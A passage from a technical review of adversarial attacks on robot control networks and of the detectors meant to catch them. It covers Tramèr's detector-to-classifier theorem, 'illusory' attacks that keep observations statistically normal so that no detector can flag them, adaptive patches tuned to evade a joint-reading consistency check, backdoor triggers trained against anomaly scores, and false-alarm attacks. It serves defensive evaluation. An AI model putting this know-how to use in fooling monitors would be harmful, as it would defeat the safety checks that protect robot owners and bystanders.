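In his terms, a detector is a classifier that may also answer "reject". It is robust on an image up to a distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. A robust classifier has to label every version correctly. The theorem is that anyone with a detector robust up to ε can build a classifier robust up to ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's.

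The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the image. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose images are points on a line, with the clean image at 0 and ε = 8. An attacker moves the image to 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8 and is certain to find an accepted image, because the detector accepts the clean image at 0. It might find an accepted image at 7 first, but that image's label is also correct, because the detector's guarantee covers everything within 8 of the clean image. If the attacker had moved the image to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9. It could then find an accepted image at 9, outside the guarantee, with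 the wrong label, so the guaranteed distance halves from 8 to 4.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender writes each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a group of three but correct only one.

The search in the second step is intractable for a neural network, so nobody could use this classifier on a robot. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit classifiers' robustness more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, existing training methods reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and fall short only on new ones. A very good detector would therefore imply a surprising advance in classification.

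Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. The results claimed for Feature Squeezing, one of the image-only detectors that Wang, Xu and Li used for comparison, implied a classifier with 67% robust accuracy, compared with 54% for the best known classifier.

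Weak testing is a likelier explanation for these claims than a series of breakthroughs. Most of the 14 teams had tried only fixed attacks. One team used adaptive attacks on handwritten digits, but allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can turn a 3 into an 8, so the detector's good score showed that the attack was poor.

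The theorem doesn't directly cover printed patches. Its proof adds two distances of ε/2 and relies on the total being at most ε, but patch sizes don't add up this way. Two small patches in opposite corners produce a change that a single patch could match only by covering nearly the whole image. The comparison with known classifiers is also weaker when the detector uses joint readings. A robust detector of that kind would imply a robust classifier that also uses joint readings, and the records for image-only classifiers don't show how hard that would be to build.

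### Observations that no detector can flag

Tramèr's theorem concerns single images, while a robot can also check whether a sequence of images makes sense. If it turns its camera left, the objects in view should move right. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary noise attacks often break such patterns, so an agent with a model of its surroundings can notice the attack. The paper then studies attacks that keep the whole sequence plausible, which it calls illusory attacks.

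Let P be the probability distribution of everything the agent observes and does over an episode without an attack, and Q the same distribution under attack. The attack is perfectly illusory if P = Q. It is ε-illusory if

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P/Q)] ≤ ε.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Römer and colleagues used to compare the actions of different models. Here ε limits the statistical difference between two kinds of episode, not the size of a change to an image.

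In one test problem, a cart has to balance a pole. Suppose the real pole leans 2 degrees to the right. The attacker shows the agent a pole leaning 2 degrees to the left, then simulates how that imaginary pole would respond to each of the agent's actions. The agent moves the cart left, as it should for a pole that leans left, and sees the pole come upright while the real pole falls further to the right. Left and right leans are equally common at the start, so the sequence the agent sees is exactly as likely as a normal one.

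No detector that relies on these observations can do better than guessing. Its alarm depends only on what the agent observed and did, and that has the same distribution with and without the attack, so the alarm rate must also be the same. A detector with false alarms in 3% of normal episodes would catch exactly 3% of attacked ones. When the distributions differ slightly, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the advantage:

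detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(KL/2).

With a divergence of 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the same detector could catch at most 13% of attacked episodes. More training data or a larger network wouldn't raise that limit.

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained ε-illusory attacks on four simulated control problems and tested them against a detector that combines anomaly scores in a cumulative sum and raises false alarms in 3% of episodes. The detector caught two earlier types of attack almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. The earlier attacks did more damage when no detector was used. When the team counted attacks as doing no damage in episodes with an alarm, the illusory attacks did the most damage on average and the earlier ones almost none.

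Ten people also watched videos of two of the problems. They recognised the earlier attacks as suspicious, but their judgements of illusory attacks did not differ significantly from their judgements of normal episodes. With only ten participants, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

These attacks require far more than a sticker attack, because the attacker must control everything the agent observes and be able to simulate how the surroundings respond. This is feasible for a pole described by a few numbers, but much harder for live video of a kitchen. All the experiments were simulated, and Franzmeyer and colleagues leave tests in real settings for future work. The result is therefore better read as a limit on detection than as a description of attacks that robots face today.

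An untouched second channel changes the result because the attacker can no longer choose everything the agent observes. If the cart also has a tilt sensor that the attacker can't reach, the camera shows 2 degrees left while the sensor reads 2 degrees right, a combination that is very unlikely in a normal episode. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such a channel "realism feedback" and give the example of an attacker who can alter a rescue robot's cameras but not its internal accelerometers.

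The second channel rules out only false inputs that contradict it. Joint readings can't contradict a false image of a mug until the robot tries to grasp the mug. If the gripper then closes completely, the readings show that nothing was there. A robot could deliberately run this check by touching an object lightly before doing anything irreversible with it.

### Adaptive tests of the joint-reading check

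Wang, Xu and Li's consistency score, which compares where the arm should be with where the network perceives it to be, relies on a channel of this kind. They tested it with two adaptive attacks. Both modify the patch that pushes actions to their extremes by adding a second, weighted goal to the attacker's objective.

In one variant, the added goal was to leave the network's features of the real arm unchanged. When this goal had a low weight, the patch still defeated the policy but distorted those features. When it had a high weight, the patch preserved them but did little more harm than a patch of random noise. Wang, Xu and Li conclude that disturbing the representation of the robot is an important part of how this patch works.

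The other variant assumed full knowledge of the detector and included the consistency score in the objective. As before, a patch optimised with little weight on evasion remained effective, but the detector caught it. Giving evasion a lot of weight made the patch harder to detect but reduced its effect to nearly that of random noise.

This is good evidence, because the team increased the weight until evasion began to work and then showed what the attacker gave up to achieve it. But it comes from two variants of one attack, against one model (OpenVLA) and one suite of ten simulated tasks (LIBERO-Spatial). The team didn't run adaptive attacks on π0, on the other three suites or on the physical arm. It also didn't adapt VLA-Hijack or the natural-looking second arm, which was the hardest attack to detect in the ordinary tests.

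The trade-off may also be specific to attacks that work through the robot's representation. An attacker who makes the network misplace the mug does not need to disturb that representation, so keeping the consistency score low might not make the attack any less effective. And when an optimisation fails to find a patch that both works and evades detection, such a patch may still exist, and a different starting point or a better search might find it.

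A trade-off between two averages also leaves out the share of runs that fail without an alarm, which is the number that matters most to an owner. That share depends on how often the misses and the failures occur in the same run.

### A smaller test on hidden triggers

An attacker who plants a hidden trigger also chooses the weights of the network that the estimator reads. Fu and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their claims, but they list four things such an attacker would have to do at once: keep the anomaly score normal, leave no small region that lowers the score when covered, preserve normal performance without the trigger, and still make the robot fail when the trigger appears. They argue that these aims compete.

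They also ran a small check in which they trained the poisoned model with a penalty for abnormal readings. They tried two penalty strengths on the Spatial suite, with 50 episodes per condition. Without the defence, the trigger still caused complete failure. With the defence, the detector caught all 50 triggered episodes at each strength and raised no false alarms. The trigger then removed about 6% of the robot's normal success at the weaker penalty and none at the stronger one.

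The attack never evaded the detector, evidently because the penalty was too weak or the training too short. Unlike Wang, Xu and Li's test, this one therefore doesn't show what an attacker would have to give up to evade detection. The two models had also received different amounts of training, so the penalties are hard to compare. Even 50 detections out of 50 are compatible with a true detection rate of about 94%. Fu and colleagues reasonably call the check a diagnostic and don't claim that the defence is certified.

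Research on text systems gives a further reason for caution. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that many published defences against prompt injection failed under stronger adaptive testing.

### When one input misleads both parts

Many separated defences, including those of Wang, Xu and Li, Fu and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues, share a network with the policy they protect.

Suppose the policy and the estimator both receive only the encoder's output, *z*. If an attacker finds a patch that gives the same *z* as an unaltered photograph with the mug 10 centimetres further left, the policy will reach 10 centimetres too far left, and the estimator will return the same score as it would for the unaltered photograph. No threshold can separate the two cases, because the estimator receives the same numbers in both. This amounts to an illusory attack on a single frame, except that the attacker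 only has to reproduce the encoder's output and the scene doesn't have to look realistic.

A printed patch probably can't produce an exact match, but an approximate one may be enough. Joint readings don't pass through the encoder, so they would still reveal a false arm position.

Giving the estimator a different encoder should make an attack harder, since one patch then has to mislead two networks. The evidence on how much harder is mixed. Noise that Chang and colleagues computed for one model rarely worked on others, but Foerster and colleagues' optimised image got past a second vision model used to check the first. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest checking observations with traditional image-processing methods that don't use a neural network, because noise designed to exploit a network wouldn't necessarily affect them. A convincing false scene would probably still fool both the network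 and the traditional methods.

To measure the problem, a team needs the estimator's miss rate on the inputs that misled the policy. The miss rate over all attacked inputs can be much lower. For example, an estimator that catches every patch that fails to affect the policy but misses half of those that succeed can have a low overall miss rate and still protect the policy poorly.

### Making the robot stop

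An attacker may only want to stop the robot from working. An evaluation that uses Tramèr's definition of a robust detector can miss this attack, because the definition counts rejecting any altered image as a success. A detector could meet the definition perfectly and still let anyone who can slightly alter the image stop the robot at will.

Causing an alarm is often easier than causing a specific mistake. The attacker only needs an input that looks abnormal enough, and doesn't have to evade the estimator or control the policy. Some attacks of this kind, such as the safety cues used in Semantic Denial of Service, need no computation.

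Wang, Xu and Li's score rises whenever something robot-like appears away from the arm, so a life-size picture of a robot arm might trigger an alarm. They also found that turning the camera raises the score, so someone who nudges the camera can cause alarms until a person recalibrates it.

Neither team tested an attack designed to cause false alarms. The closest evidence comes from harmless patches, including the random noise that Wang, Xu and Li used to set their threshold. Fu and colleagues placed a white or grey patch, 10% in size, in the image during one task and got no alarms in 20 episodes with either. So these estimators don't raise an alarm for every unfamiliar object, but an attacker would look for objects that trigger one.

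The damage from a false alarm depends on the fallback and on when the alarm occurs. For the delivery robot, stopping was far worse halfway across the road than at the kerb, so an attacker who can control the timing will trigger the alarm while the robot is crossing. An average false-alarm rate cannot be used to estimate this risk, because the attacker's alarms do not occur at random.

Making the fallback less disruptive is a better remedy than raising the alarm threshold, which would make the robot harder to stop but easier to deceive. For example, the robot could mask one region, look again or slow down before stopping. Sinha and colleagues' controller limits the danger of a provoked alarm, but not the lost work. Many patches that would trigger an alarm would also have made an undefended robot fail, so the estimator adds a new weakness only where it reacts to something that the policy would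 have handled without trouble.

### What a sound test would report

Tests of a separated defence should include attacks on the reliability estimator, on the part that chooses actions, on both together, and on the response to an alarm. The attacker should know the whole design, including the threshold.

| Target | Attacker's aim | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Make the robot fail, ignoring the estimator | Failure rate with and without the defence |
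| Estimator alone | Make a false input look reliable | Miss rate at the threshold in use |
| Both together | Make the robot fail without an alarm | Share of runs that fail silently |
| Estimator, in reverse | Cause an alarm when the policy would have coped | Share of tasks stopped, and time lost |
| Response | Make the mask or fallback itself do harm | Harm that occurs after an alarm |

The team should also show that its attacks are strong enough to be informative. One way is to relax the limits on the attacker until the defence fails. If a patch that covers the entire image still can't break a defence that relies on that camera alone, something is wrong with the attack. Another way is to increase the weight on evasion until the attack goes undetected, as Wang, Xu and Li did, and report how much harm it can still do. The team should report the number of attacks, models and tasks alongside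 the headline result.

Finally, the test should run whole tasks, with the robot's actions affecting its next images, and count how they end. Suppose two defences each face 100 attacked runs:

| Defence | Task finished safely | Safe fallback | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 78 | 2 |

If a fallback has a loss of 1 and an unsafe outcome a loss of 50, A's total loss is 520 and B's is 178, so B is better. If an unsafe outcome has a loss of only 5, the totals are 70 for A and 88 for B, so A is better. A detection rate or an AUROC can't show which is better, because neither measures what the robot did after the alarm.
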